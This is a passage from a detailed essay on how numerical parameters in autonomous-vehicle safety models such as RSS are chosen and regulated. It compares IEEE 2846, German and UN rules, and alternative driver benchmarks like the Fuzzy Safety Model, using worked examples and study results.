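| No car in front, snow | 6 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Almost all of the fixed version's failures were lateral. It took bends too fast for the snow and slid out of its lane, or braked and steered harder than the grip allowed. Its following distance was usually long enough, which fits the earlier calculation that snow under both cars adds little to the gap needed. The experiment is therefore good evidence for slowing down on slippery bends and weaker evidence that a fixed RSS following distance fails in snow. On the wet road, a longer gap helped because the car could brake gently and keep enough grip for steering.

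When the front car held a steady speed, the adaptive system increased its average gap from 24 metres on a clear day to 48 metres on an unlit night. The fixed version stayed at 24 metres and also completed every run, so this test doesn't show that the extra distance prevented a crash.

The researchers tested this in a simulator, where the snow was only a texture on the road and they had matched the friction table to the simulated grip. The safety guarantee depends on the table's value being right for the road under the car, but even in simulation the trained model mislabelled the surface in about 6 of 1,056 test images. At one label every two seconds, that is about ten wrong labels an hour, although mistakes would probably cluster in ambiguous scenes and many would be harmless. The model also has no label for ice. A car at 25 m/s travels 50 metres between labels, so it can be on a new surface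 before the friction value changes.

### A public rule with private numbers

If a fixed rule sets the response time and braking limits, anyone can calculate the required gap from the two speeds. If each car's software sets these values as it drives, two cars side by side may have different required gaps. Suppose a car at 25 m/s follows another at the same speed, 35 metres behind, on a damp road. Its software labels the road dry and assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s², so the required gap is 30 metres and the car is classed as safe. Another manufacturer's software labels the same road wet and assumes 3.9 m/s², which raises the required gap to 60 metres and makes the situation dangerous. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the two collide, whether the rear car was already breaking the rule before the crash can depend on its software's label, which the driver in front has no way to know.

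A manufacturer would also benefit from optimistic labels, which would give its cars shorter gaps, a smoother ride and fewer breaches of their own limits. An engineer could partly address this by publishing the table that turns conditions into numbers. The friction table in *VLM-CASE* is short enough for a regulator to print, with one value for each of three surfaces. People could then check the numbers in advance, as they can with a fixed rule, and an investigator could compare the label with the camera image after a crash, though people might still disagree about whether a damp road was wet. *SafeCast* learns its limits from driving data and has no such table, so an investigator would have to rerun the software to find out what gap it treated as safe.

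## Who sets the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that the parameter values "should be determined to some reasonable values by regulation", not by manufacturers alone, because each value sets what drivers may assume about everybody else. They also wanted manufacturers and regulators to discuss the values while self-driving cars were still in development. Since then, a standards body has specified which assumptions a model must make, but has left the values open. Lawmakers have fixed a few numbers, mostly for other purposes.

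### Mobileye's case for a public decision

Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, presented RSS as a way to start a discussion among manufacturers, industry groups and regulators. In reply to critics who thought its purpose was to protect manufacturers from liability, he wrote that a car under RSS must not cause a collision even if it has the right of way, and that it may break a traffic law to avoid one, for example by crossing a solid line.

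A car following RSS may not, however, cause a minor crash to avoid a serious one. Shashua's reason was that judgements of severity are subjective and can miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. If society wanted to allow this, he wrote, engineers could add a rule of "blame transitivity", which would make whoever started a chain of events responsible for all of it. The rule would also answer the objection that RSS does not blame a driver whose needless braking causes a crash further back. Shashua therefore left society to decide part of the model's structure as well as its numbers.

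He also challenged critics to find an accident in which the blame assigned under RSS differs from common sense. He reported that Mobileye had found none in a US government study that sorted 6 million crashes into 37 scenarios. But the challenge is hard to settle until somebody chooses the parameter values. In the earlier example, the value of a_max,brake determines whether the driver who brakes for a child or the driver behind is to blame under RSS.

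Shashua also made a commercial argument for a shared model. Without one, he expected companies to compete over who had more sensors or test miles, which would make the cars too expensive without guaranteeing safety. A public formula would suit Mobileye, which planned to sell affordable systems for millions of cars and argued that test miles prove little. Mobileye's commercial interest is a reason for somebody else to check the values, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

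### A standard made of symbols

The IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, took up the question in a working group with members from carmakers, suppliers, universities and governments. The group reviewed RSS, NVIDIA's Safety Force Field and a method called Rulebooks, according to an IEEE status report (2021). The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human. The standard does not require any particular model.

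Slides on the final draft by IEEE (2022) show how the list works. When an automated vehicle follows another road user, the entry is:

β_lon(t) ≤ β_max,lon

Here β_lon(t) is how hard the road user ahead brakes at time t, and β_max,lon, which is the same quantity as a_max,brake, is the hardest braking that the model assumes. The entry is the same whether the road user ahead is a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The standard doesn't give a value for β_max,lon, so the developer has to supply one.

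The table gives some of the other entries in words.

| Situation | What the model must bound for other road users |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside a vehicle | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between two vehicles (for the one behind) | Highest acceleration, least braking, longest response time |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
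| Junction with a clear view | Hardest and least braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Junction with hidden road users | Hardest braking, fastest change of direction, highest acceleration lengthwise and sideways |

The table includes all four parameters of the RSS distance formula, but three of them apply to a different car than in RSS. In RSS, the response time, a_max,accel and a_min,brake are mainly commitments about the car that is keeping its distance, while in the IEEE list they are assumptions about the car behind the automated vehicle. The standard therefore covers what an automated car may assume about the vehicles around it and leaves the car's own performance to other rules.

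The assumptions concern behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the draft defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The first half is about physics. A car with ordinary tyres can't brake at 30 m/s², so developers don't have to plan for it. The second half is about frequency, but the definition includes no rate below which a developer may ignore an event. Read literally, "measurable" would also make the standard stricter as researchers record more traffic, because rarer events would appear in the data.

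The draft of IEEE 2846 doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, although the slides call it the only standard that "provides a framework for acceptable risk". Its methods for checking a model include no pass or fail criteria for a given scenario. An assessor can check that a model has a value for β_max,lon, but to reject 5 m/s² as too low, the assessor would have to argue from the definition that harder braking is reasonably foreseeable. The published scope is more modest than the slides. It excludes errors of perception and prediction, and states that the standard doesn't guarantee safety in all scenarios, according to IEEE's working group page, *WG*.

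### Filling in the symbols

To help developers choose values, the working group published a review of 30 technical documents alongside the standard. The slides list the pedestrian speeds it found. The average at crosswalks was 1.5 m/s in one source and 1.93 m/s in another. In a laboratory, the fastest walkers reached 1.8 m/s and the fastest joggers 4 m/s. The highest figure, for a running jaywalker, was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

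The pedestrian speed a developer chooses from this range strongly affects how fast the car can drive. A pedestrian 5 metres from the car's path reaches it in 2.8 seconds at a walking speed of 1.8 m/s, but in 0.4 seconds at a sprinter's 12.4 m/s. A car at 50 km/h covers 39 metres in 2.8 seconds and 6 metres in 0.4 seconds. With the baseline values used earlier, it needs about 35 metres to stop. It can therefore keep its speed near the pedestrian if the developer chooses the walking speed, but has to slow down sharply if the developer chooses the sprinting speed.

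Jack Weast illustrated the same problem for braking. He worked for Intel and Mobileye, chaired the IEEE group and co-wrote the study of braking physics described earlier. In his undated slides, *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, he asked what value to assume for the hardest braking of the car in front and listed six real vehicles. The table adds the minimum RSS gap for each, with both cars at 25 m/s and the other baseline values unchanged.

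| Car in front | Hardest braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 Honda Civic | 8.19 m/s² | 59.1 m |
| 2015 Ford F150 | 8.84 m/s² | 61.9 m |
| 2016 Jeep Cherokee | 9.67 m/s² | 64.9 m |
| 2016 Mazda CX5 | 10.17 m/s² | 66.5 m |
| 2018 Corvette Z06 | 12.45 m/s² | 72.1 m |
| 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 | 12.57 m/s² | 72.4 m |

All six can brake harder than the baseline's 8 m/s², and three can brake harder than 10 m/s². Weast noted that the Porsche stops 13 metres sooner than the Civic, but the sports cars' distances are for stops from 100 km/h and the others' are for stops from 60 mph (97 km/h). If both cars braked from 60 mph, the Porsche would stop about 15 metres sooner.

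A cautious regulator could set a_max,brake at 12.57 m/s², which would add about 14 metres to the baseline gap at this speed. That is a substantial loss of road space, though much smaller than the loss from assuming that the car in front stops instantly. Weast wrote that the values are "dynamic based on the situation" and did not recommend a single number. His position is difficult to reconcile with Mobileye's request that regulation fix the values. A regulator could satisfy both by fixing a table of values for different conditions, as the 2017 paper suggested for wet and icy roads.

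The IEEE addressed the question of values again in IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice that offers guidance on applying the standard. According to IEEE (2025), it covers identifying values that suit the situation, updating them as the situation develops, and checking them by analysing how the model behaves with them. For example, a developer who followed it might assume a higher speed for a pedestrian who starts to run.

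The last task requires a performance objective, and the practice refers to different kinds. A developer who wants the fewest possible crashes will prefer a higher β_max,lon than one who also wants the car to keep up with dense traffic, so both can follow the practice and arrive at different gaps. The practice makes the choice more orderly and easier to explain to an assessor, but the result still depends on who chose the objective.

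A 2025 amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a, has almost the same scope as the original. Both cover a minimum set of assumptions and exclude perception errors. IEEE (2022) lists no active projects for the working group, so the group is not preparing another document on values.

### The few numbers in law

In the January 2022 slides, the IEEE group named what it described as the only two precedents at the time for putting such assumptions into regulation. One was a sentence attributed to German regulation, which allowed an automated vehicle to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². RSS needs this kind of value, and with the other baseline values, this one would give a gap of 66 metres at 25 m/s.

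The sentence is not in the current German ordinance on autonomous vehicles. The government's draft of February 2022, published by the Bundesrat (2022), the chamber that represents the German states, already required an "appropriate" safety distance, to be determined under section 4 of the road traffic code. That section, which also applies to human drivers, generally requires enough room to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but doesn't specify how hard that vehicle might brake. A copy of the ordinance as amended in May 2026, on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, has the same wording. German law on following distance therefore relies on the kind of phrase that RSS was meant to replace.

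The ordinance does fix numbers for other situations:

| Value | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| More than 3 s | Time that traffic with priority must have before it reaches the point where the paths cross |
| 0.1 s | The automated vehicle's reaction time when another vehicle cuts in |
| 6 m/s² | Its braking in that case |
| 2.4 m/s² | Its braking in that case if it is designed for standing or unbelted passengers |
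| 7 km/h | The highest speed of a crossing pedestrian in the collision-avoidance criteria |
| 25 km/h | The highest speed of a crossing cyclist in the same criteria |

Only the last two values, like the IEEE entries, limit how other people may behave. A limit of 7 km/h covers a brisk walk but not Mobileye's example of a child running at 10 km/h. However, the ordinance separately requires the vehicle to avoid any collision it can by emergency braking or by swerving without endangering others.

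The three-second rule, like the two-second rule for following, sets a distance proportional to speed. At 50 km/h it gives a car with priority 42 metres, more than the 35 metres the car needs to stop with the baseline values. At 100 km/h it gives 83 metres, but the car needs 118. Above about 64 km/h, where the two distances are equal, a vehicle could satisfy the German rule and still pull out too close under RSS.

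For cut-ins, the ordinance provides a formula that is close in spirit to RSS. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle enters its lane, exceeds a threshold. The published thresholds match this calculation:

threshold = v_rel / (2a) + reaction time + half the time the brakes need to reach full force

Here v_rel is the difference in speed and a is the braking rate. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the threshold is 0.46 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 0.71 seconds. The duty also applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it entered the lane.

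Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car cuts in at 80 km/h. Under the German ordinance, the automated car must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 4 metres. The baseline RSS gap for the same speeds is 87 metres. The difference is so large because the RSS gap applies to the driver cutting in, who is reckless if the gap is any smaller and must stop moving sideways. The German threshold applies to the automated car, and marks how late a cut-in can be before the authorities stop expecting that car to avoid the crash.

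RSS can use such a threshold because it also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can. The German values of 0.1 seconds and 6 m/s² define when it can. However, the calculation works only if the car that cuts in holds its speed. If that car also brakes, 4 metres is far too little.

None of these values is strictly binding. A manufacturer may depart from the test values and the three-second rule if it justifies and documents the change according to the state of the art. The ordinance treats this requirement as met if the manufacturer follows ISO 26262. That standard covers only hardware faults and software bugs, so a manufacturer could use it to document a shorter time gap without addressing whether the gap is long enough for traffic.

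The IEEE group's other precedent was UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. As the slides quote it, any braking by the system of more than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The group took this to define which behaviour of a vehicle in front is reasonably foreseeable. That goes beyond the quoted sentence, which covers only the system's own braking. The 5 m/s² threshold corresponds more closely to a_min,brake, assuming a system should be able to handle foreseeable events without an emergency manoeuvre.

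Suppose a regulator combined the two precedents and set a_min,brake to 5 m/s² and a_max,brake to 10 m/s². With the baseline's response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap at 25 m/s would be 49 metres, or just under two seconds of travel. With a response time of 1 second, it would be 68 metres. The regulator would therefore also have to set the response time and acceleration before anyone could calculate a distance.

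An amended version of the regulation took effect on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*. It raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) reports. At 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 130 metres to stop after the brakes take hold, so the assumed braking of the vehicle in front matters much more than in slow traffic. The regulation also uses models of a competent driver to decide which crashes a system must avoid. The next section describes this alternative to RSS.

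### Regulators, standards bodies, manufacturers or courts?

There is a good argument for Mobileye's preference that regulators set the numbers. The value of a_max,brake determines who is to blame when a car brakes hard, so a manufacturer can't fairly set it alone when it also affects people who never bought a self-driving car, such as the driver in front. A public value also lets everyone calculate the required gap in advance.

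Regulators tend to move slowly, though. In December 2020, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed that manufacturers follow industry standards and present a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough. Koopman (2023) described the proposal as stagnant in a March 2023 talk, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, according to a student's notes of the discussion. He also expected regulators to change their rules mainly after high-profile crashes.

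The IEEE group argues that government and industry need technology-neutral guidance that the industry can agree on, which is the main argument for standards bodies. Engineers in such a group understand the models, and their companies have to use the result. But companies with different sensors, brakes and business plans can agree more easily on which quantities to bound than on the bounds themselves, which may be one reason the standard gives only symbols for the bounds. IEEE standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The IEEE charges for the text of 2846 and 3321, while the German ordinance is free to read.

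Manufacturers set the numbers by default wherever law and standards leave them open. Shashua's essay gives a reason to let them choose some of the values, although he didn't use it that way. Machines, he wrote, "always know their reaction time and braking power". If that were true, a manufacturer would be the best judge of the response time, a_max,accel and a_min,brake for its own car, and inspectors could test the car against those values. The claim is too strong for braking, which depends on tyres, temperature and the road surface. Testing can still reveal a false claim about a car's brakes on a given surface, but no test of the rear car can show how hard the car in front will brake. This suggests letting manufacturers declare their own car's values and having a public authority set a_max,brake. The German ordinance instead fixes the automated vehicle's own reaction time and braking for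 cut-ins, and leaves the braking of the vehicle in front to the general traffic code.

Courts decide the questions that remain, as they already do for the duty of care. A judge can consider facts that a formula ignores, such as the child who made the front driver brake. But courts rule only after somebody has been hurt, and an engineer can't work out which value of a_max,brake to program from a finding that 40 metres was careless on a wet evening. The German ordinance refers to the ordinary traffic code for following distance, so disputes about an automated car's gap will probably depend on how courts interpret that code.

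### Competitors at the same table

The companies that discuss these values also compete with one another. In March 2019, NVIDIA announced Safety Force Field, and Mobileye publicly accused it of copying RSS. The IEEE group later reviewed both models as contributions to the same standard. The standard listed symbols instead of naming either model, which avoided favouring one competitor.

RSS still influenced the work. The slides list attributes that a safety model might have, and several closely match RSS, such as defining a hazardous situation, defining proper responses and distinguishing the road user who starts a conflict from the one who responds. The group's stated aim of an "open, transparent and technology neutral" standard also repeats, almost word for word, the title of Weast's slides, in which he offered RSS to regulators as a neutral benchmark for the safety of everybody's vehicles.

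Weast stepped down as chair in 2022. A June status report by IEEE (2022) links the departure to a new position at Intel and doesn't mention any dispute. Francesca Favaro of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, became acting chair, and Kevin Gay of Uber, then secretary, has since become chair. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, therefore no longer led the group when it produced the later guidance on choosing values.

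### Safe enough for whom?

Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the study of braking physics, starts instead by asking how safe an automated car has to be. In his 2023 talk, he called the governance of deployment the most important ethical issue for autonomous vehicles and asked, "Who decides 'safe enough' based on what data?"

Suppose, for illustration, that the car in front brakes harder than a_max,brake, the assumed maximum, once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that in one in a hundred of those cases the rear car is at its minimum gap and can't escape. The assumption then leads to a crash about once in a million hours. A higher a_max,brake would make these crashes rarer but lengthen every car's minimum gap. Traffic data can help estimate both effects, but they can't determine how many crashes to accept in exchange for shorter gaps.

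Many companies answer that their cars will be safer than human drivers. The German ordinance similarly requires tests that can show an automated vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. Koopman objects that this depends on which drivers are used for comparison. In 2019, the United States had 1.11 road deaths per 100 million miles, but the rate was 0.51 in Massachusetts and 1.73 in South Carolina. Alcohol was involved in 28% of deaths. An automated car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Fitting RSS values to recorded traffic raises the same problem, since a researcher has to decide whose driving to use.

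Koopman lists several principles that engineers use to set a risk target, and they would lead to different numbers. GAMAB, named for its French initials, requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one, which would favour gaps like those people keep now. ALARP requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a designer would keep lengthening the gap until the drawbacks became extreme. According to the student's notes, Koopman suggested aiming for a hundredfold improvement on human drivers. One factor of ten would allow for uncertainty about how the cars perform, and the other for the possibility that risk shifts from some groups to others.

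German legislators have argued over a similar question, but about wording rather than numbers. The government's ordinance originally allowed an authority to approve an operating area for autonomous vehicles only if they would not endanger people there. The text in force forbids only considerable danger beyond the general risk from ordinary local traffic. Members of the lower house of parliament described the change as a considerable weakening in a question to the government (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023). The new wording is more realistic, since no vehicle can drive without some danger to others. It also requires an authority in each German state to judge what level of danger is normal there and how much more is "considerable".

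Koopman wants companies to publish a prediction of how safe their cars will be, open their data and processes to scrutiny, and include the concerns of other affected people. Shashua also wrote that safety would require "transparency and society's acceptance". But neither his essay nor Weast's slides give the response time or braking values that Mobileye's cars use. The German ordinance requires a manufacturer to prove its vehicle's safety to the federal motor transport authority and to give the safety documentation to the vehicle's keeper. Neither duty lets other drivers find out what an automated car behind them assumes about their brakes.

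## What other ways are there to make the same norm precise?

A regulator who sets every value in RSS has also chosen RSS over other models of careful driving. Some alternatives make the car brake in proportion to the danger instead of at a single threshold. Others simulate a good human driver, and engineers use the result to decide which crashes an automated car should have avoided.

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation discussed in the previous section, contains models of both kinds. Annex 3 of the text published by UNECE classifies a critical situation as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" avoids the crash, and otherwise as unpreventable. An engineer can run the same situation twice, once with the automated car and once with the simulated driver in its place. If only the automated car crashes, it has failed to match the competent and careful driver.

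RSS differs in that it limits how a car may drive at every moment. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warn that rules about how to drive are more likely to force manufacturers into poor designs than rules about which crashes to avoid.

### A degree of danger between 0 and 1

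Mattas and colleagues also proposed one of the two driver models in the annex, the Fuzzy Safety Model. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. A membership function assigns each gap its degree.

When another vehicle is changing lanes, the model first checks whether the two paths will cross. It ignores a vehicle that is moving sideways so slowly that the car will have passed before the vehicle reaches its path. Otherwise it calculates two distances, where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, τ is the reaction time, b_comf and b_max are the rear car's comfortable and hardest braking, and b_front is the front car's hardest braking:

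d_safe = v_r τ + v_r² / (2 b_comf) − v_f² / (2 b_front) + 2 m

d_unsafe = v_r τ + v_r² / (2 b_max) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

Both distances, d_safe and d_unsafe, use the RSS formula but assume the rear car doesn't accelerate during its reaction time. RSS has a single value, a_min,brake, for the rear car's braking, while the fuzzy model uses comfortable braking for d_safe and the hardest braking for d_unsafe. Gaps between the two distances are borderline. The model subtracts 2 metres from the actual gap and uses the result to set a degree of danger, which is 0 at d_safe or more, 1 at d_unsafe or less, and changes linearly in between. The car brakes at this degree multiplied by b_comf.

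A separate "critical" degree applies when the rear car is faster. It is calculated as if the front car holds its speed, and it rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks from the distance needed for comfortable braking to the distance needed for the hardest braking. If the degree is above 0, the rear car brakes at b_comf + degree × (b_max − b_comf).

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the values in the regulation: a reaction time of 0.75 s, b_comf of 4 m/s², b_max of 6 m/s² and b_front of 7 m/s². For two cars at 25 m/s, d_safe is 54.2 metres and d_unsafe is 26.2 metres. At a gap of 40 metres, the model uses 38, so the degree of danger is (54.2 − 38) / (54.2 − 26.2), or 0.58. The rear car brakes at 0.58 × 4, or 2.3 m/s². With the baseline RSS values, the minimum gap is 58.2 metres, so a rear car at 40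 metres must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

| Gap at 25 m/s | RSS, baseline values | Fuzzy model, degree of danger | Fuzzy model, braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 55 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more | 0.04 | 0.2 m/s² |
| 50 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more | 0.22 | 0.9 m/s² |
| 40 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more | 0.58 | 2.3 m/s² |
| 25 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more | 1 | 4 m/s² |

The two models start to respond at almost the same gap, 58.2 metres for RSS and 56.2 for the fuzzy model, but they respond differently at gaps just below that. At 55 metres, the fuzzy model brakes more weakly than a car slows in the regulation's other driver model when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

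The degree of danger depends on the parameters as much as the RSS distance does. Mattas and colleagues used 3 m/s² for comfortable braking in their 2022 tests. With that value, the model starts braking at 82 metres instead of 56, and the degree of danger at 40 metres rises from 0.58 to 0.78. The braking at 40 metres is still 2.3 m/s², because the model multiplies the higher degree by a lower comfortable braking rate.

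The model also has abrupt steps. Suppose a car at 25 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. At 97 metres it should brake at 0.6 m/s², but at just under 96.9 metres the critical degree rises above 0 and the required braking jumps to 4 m/s². In practice the driver would never brake gently, because the car covers almost 19 metres during the reaction time. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that their two degrees are very similar for a stationary obstacle, and they attribute this to the simplicity of the formulas.

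*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* simplifies the model further by using only its safety checks and recording each situation as safe or unsafe. This makes the model easier to compare with other metrics, but removes the main feature that distinguishes it from RSS.

### Four models on the same cut-ins

Mattas and colleagues compared RSS and the fuzzy model with two older models from Regulation 157. One requires the automated car to avoid a crash with a vehicle cutting in if the time to collision is longer than the difference in speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. The German cut-in rule described earlier has the same form.

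The other is the annex's competent-driver model, which simulates a person step by step. Vehicles normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of their lane. Once a vehicle drifts further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the time to collision is undefined, so neither older model would brake for a vehicle that cut in 5 metres ahead.

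The researchers first simulated cut-ins at many speeds and distances. When the other vehicle moved over slowly from far ahead, RSS and the fuzzy model started braking earlier than the older models and avoided crashes that those models didn't. RSS also caused some crashes when a much slower vehicle was close ahead and drifting over gently. A car that kept its speed would have passed it in time, but the simulated RSS driver braked and hit it.

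This last result is weaker evidence against RSS than it looks. Mattas and colleagues had their RSS driver brake whenever stopping its own sideways movement did not restore a safe distance. Under the 2017 definitions, the drifting car must respond in this case, and the other car must brake only if braking would avoid a crash.

The researchers then took the 99 most severe cut-ins from highD, the German motorway recordings. In each, the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. None ended in a crash, so a good model should class all 99 as preventable. To check for excessive caution, they also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes and counted any braking as a false alarm.

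| Model | Cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable, of 99 | False alarms, of 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision formula | 14 | 0 |
| Competent-driver model | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the older models classed as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They saw the cut-ins coming and slowed down early. A regulator who used those models would excuse an automated car for crashes that ordinary drivers avoided without much effort.

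The fuzzy model raised a false alarm for about 6.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.3% for RSS. Its braking was usually mild, but the RSS driver braked hard every time and in one case slowed by 25 m/s. Mattas and colleagues argue that such sudden braking would surprise other drivers. They attribute it to the sharp line between safe and unsafe, and expect other parameter values to change how hard the driver brakes but not the pattern. The comparison did not include the preventive braking that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added in *Vision Zero* to avoid this problem.

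The chosen parameters also favoured hard braking. Mattas and colleagues set both a_min,brake and a_max,brake to 6 m/s², which gives a minimum gap of 29 metres at 25 m/s, half the baseline figure. They let the RSS driver brake at up to 7.6 m/s² and the fuzzy driver at up to 6 m/s². With the baseline values, an RSS driver would have started braking at twice the distance and could have braked at 4 m/s².

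The competent-driver model may have been at a disadvantage too. The regulation sets its recognition time at 0.4 seconds, but Mattas and colleagues describe a fixed sideways distance of 0.72 metres. The two are equivalent only when a vehicle moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, the modelled driver would take 1.2 seconds to recognise the risk under the fixed distance, which could explain some of the nine errors.

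The recordings contain no crashes, so the study can't show whether a model classes unpreventable situations as preventable. A model that classed every situation as preventable would have scored perfectly on the 99 cut-ins. The researchers were also testing their own model, and they describe the small sample as the main limitation.

### Do the simulated drivers drive like people?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both of the annex's driver models on more dangerous events. They used 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model brake instead. Without any braking,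 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

The competent-driver model braked in 34 events, typically half a second later than the real driver, and crashed in three of them. The delay comes from the model's fixed timing. A real driver responds faster to a more urgent threat, but the model has no measure of urgency. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a vehicle 1.8 metres wide cuts in at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, it is already about 0.7 metres into the car's lane when the simulated driver starts to brake. At 1.8 m/s, it is about 1.6 metres in. All three crashes involved vehicles that moved over quickly.

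Its rule for a vehicle braking ahead has a similar weakness. According to the annex, the simulated driver starts to recognise the risk when that vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s². Read literally, this rule means the driver would never react to a vehicle that braked to a standstill at 4.9 m/s².

The fuzzy model had no crashes in the 38 events. It typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver, and in five events more than two seconds earlier. In one event it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues believe the volunteers were average drivers or worse, partly because two-thirds were under 35, so some of the earlier braking is what one would want from a careful driver. But the fuzzy model also seemed to respond to small sideways movements that people ignore.

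A regulator whose benchmark reacts too late will excuse automated cars for crashes that people avoid, while one whose benchmark reacts too early can demand more than any person could do. Olleja and colleagues imagine a vehicle that drifts slightly in its lane, as vehicles often do, and then, a second or two later, suddenly cuts in. A benchmark that braked at the first drift would avoid the crash, so the regulator would class the crash as preventable, even though a careful human might have hit the vehicle.

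Waymo's researchers model a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict, or NIEON. As Olleja and colleagues describe it, this driver reacts when other road users do something unexpected. The reaction time therefore depends on how the situation develops, whereas the competent-driver model always uses 1.15 seconds. The NIEON driver might take longer to react to a slow drift than to a sudden swerve. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future benchmarks, but did not test it on their near-crashes.

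The choice of benchmark affects many verdicts. Xiao and colleagues trained software to steer a simulated vehicle into conflict with an automated car in scenes from recorded city traffic, which produced 408 collisions. They then replayed each collision with a reference driver in place of the automated car, braking along the same path.

| Reference driver | Share of the 408 collisions avoided |
|---|---|
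| RSS | 97.1% |
| Fuzzy model | 88.7% |
| Japanese competent-driver model | 79.7% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

The three reference drivers therefore produced conflicting results for 24% of the collisions, about 98 in all. The software had been trained to produce collisions that a careful driver would avoid, so the percentages don't describe ordinary crashes. They also understate what a person could do, since the reference drivers can brake but not steer. This limitation matters more at roundabouts, where the fuzzy model avoided only 57.5% of the collisions.

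Britain has so far stated its benchmark only in words. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase is almost the same as in Regulation 157, but the Act doesn't attach a model to it. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that most simulated tests focus on avoiding collisions and don't match what regulators require for authorising and monitoring the cars. They propose a framework that also assesses broader driving behaviour, in single scenarios and over a vehicle's whole record. This seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "careful", since a driver can be careless for years without hitting anybody.

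International guidance may also leave the choice open. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison, and would not treat any approach as better by default. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and allow for differences between countries. They could use a simulated driver or data on real drivers, and would have to justify their selection of those drivers.

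### Safety Force Field and temporal logic

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop in its lane. The software calculates where each road user would be at every moment if it started its procedure now. If two of them would occupy the same place at the same time, the situation is unsafe. A function called the safety potential measures the size of this conflict, and each of the two must do at least as much to reduce it as its safety procedure would. According to Mattas and colleagues, NVIDIA verified the algorithm in simulation.

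Because this method compares positions throughout the stop, it can detect a kind of crash that the original RSS formula misses, in which a car with strong brakes hits a vehicle while both are still moving. Its result still depends on the assumed braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres apart, and the front car's procedure is to brake at 8 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes. If its procedure is to brake at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 51.6 metres and the paths conflict, but at 6 m/s² it needs only 25.5 metres and they don't.

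Researchers can also keep the RSS rules as they are and measure by how much a drive meets or breaks them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "whenever the gap is too short, the car brakes within half a second". Hekmatnejad and colleagues translated RSS into this language in 2019, so a computer can check recorded drives against the rules and calculate a robustness score. The score is positive if the drive met the rule and negative if it broke the rule, and its size measures by how much.

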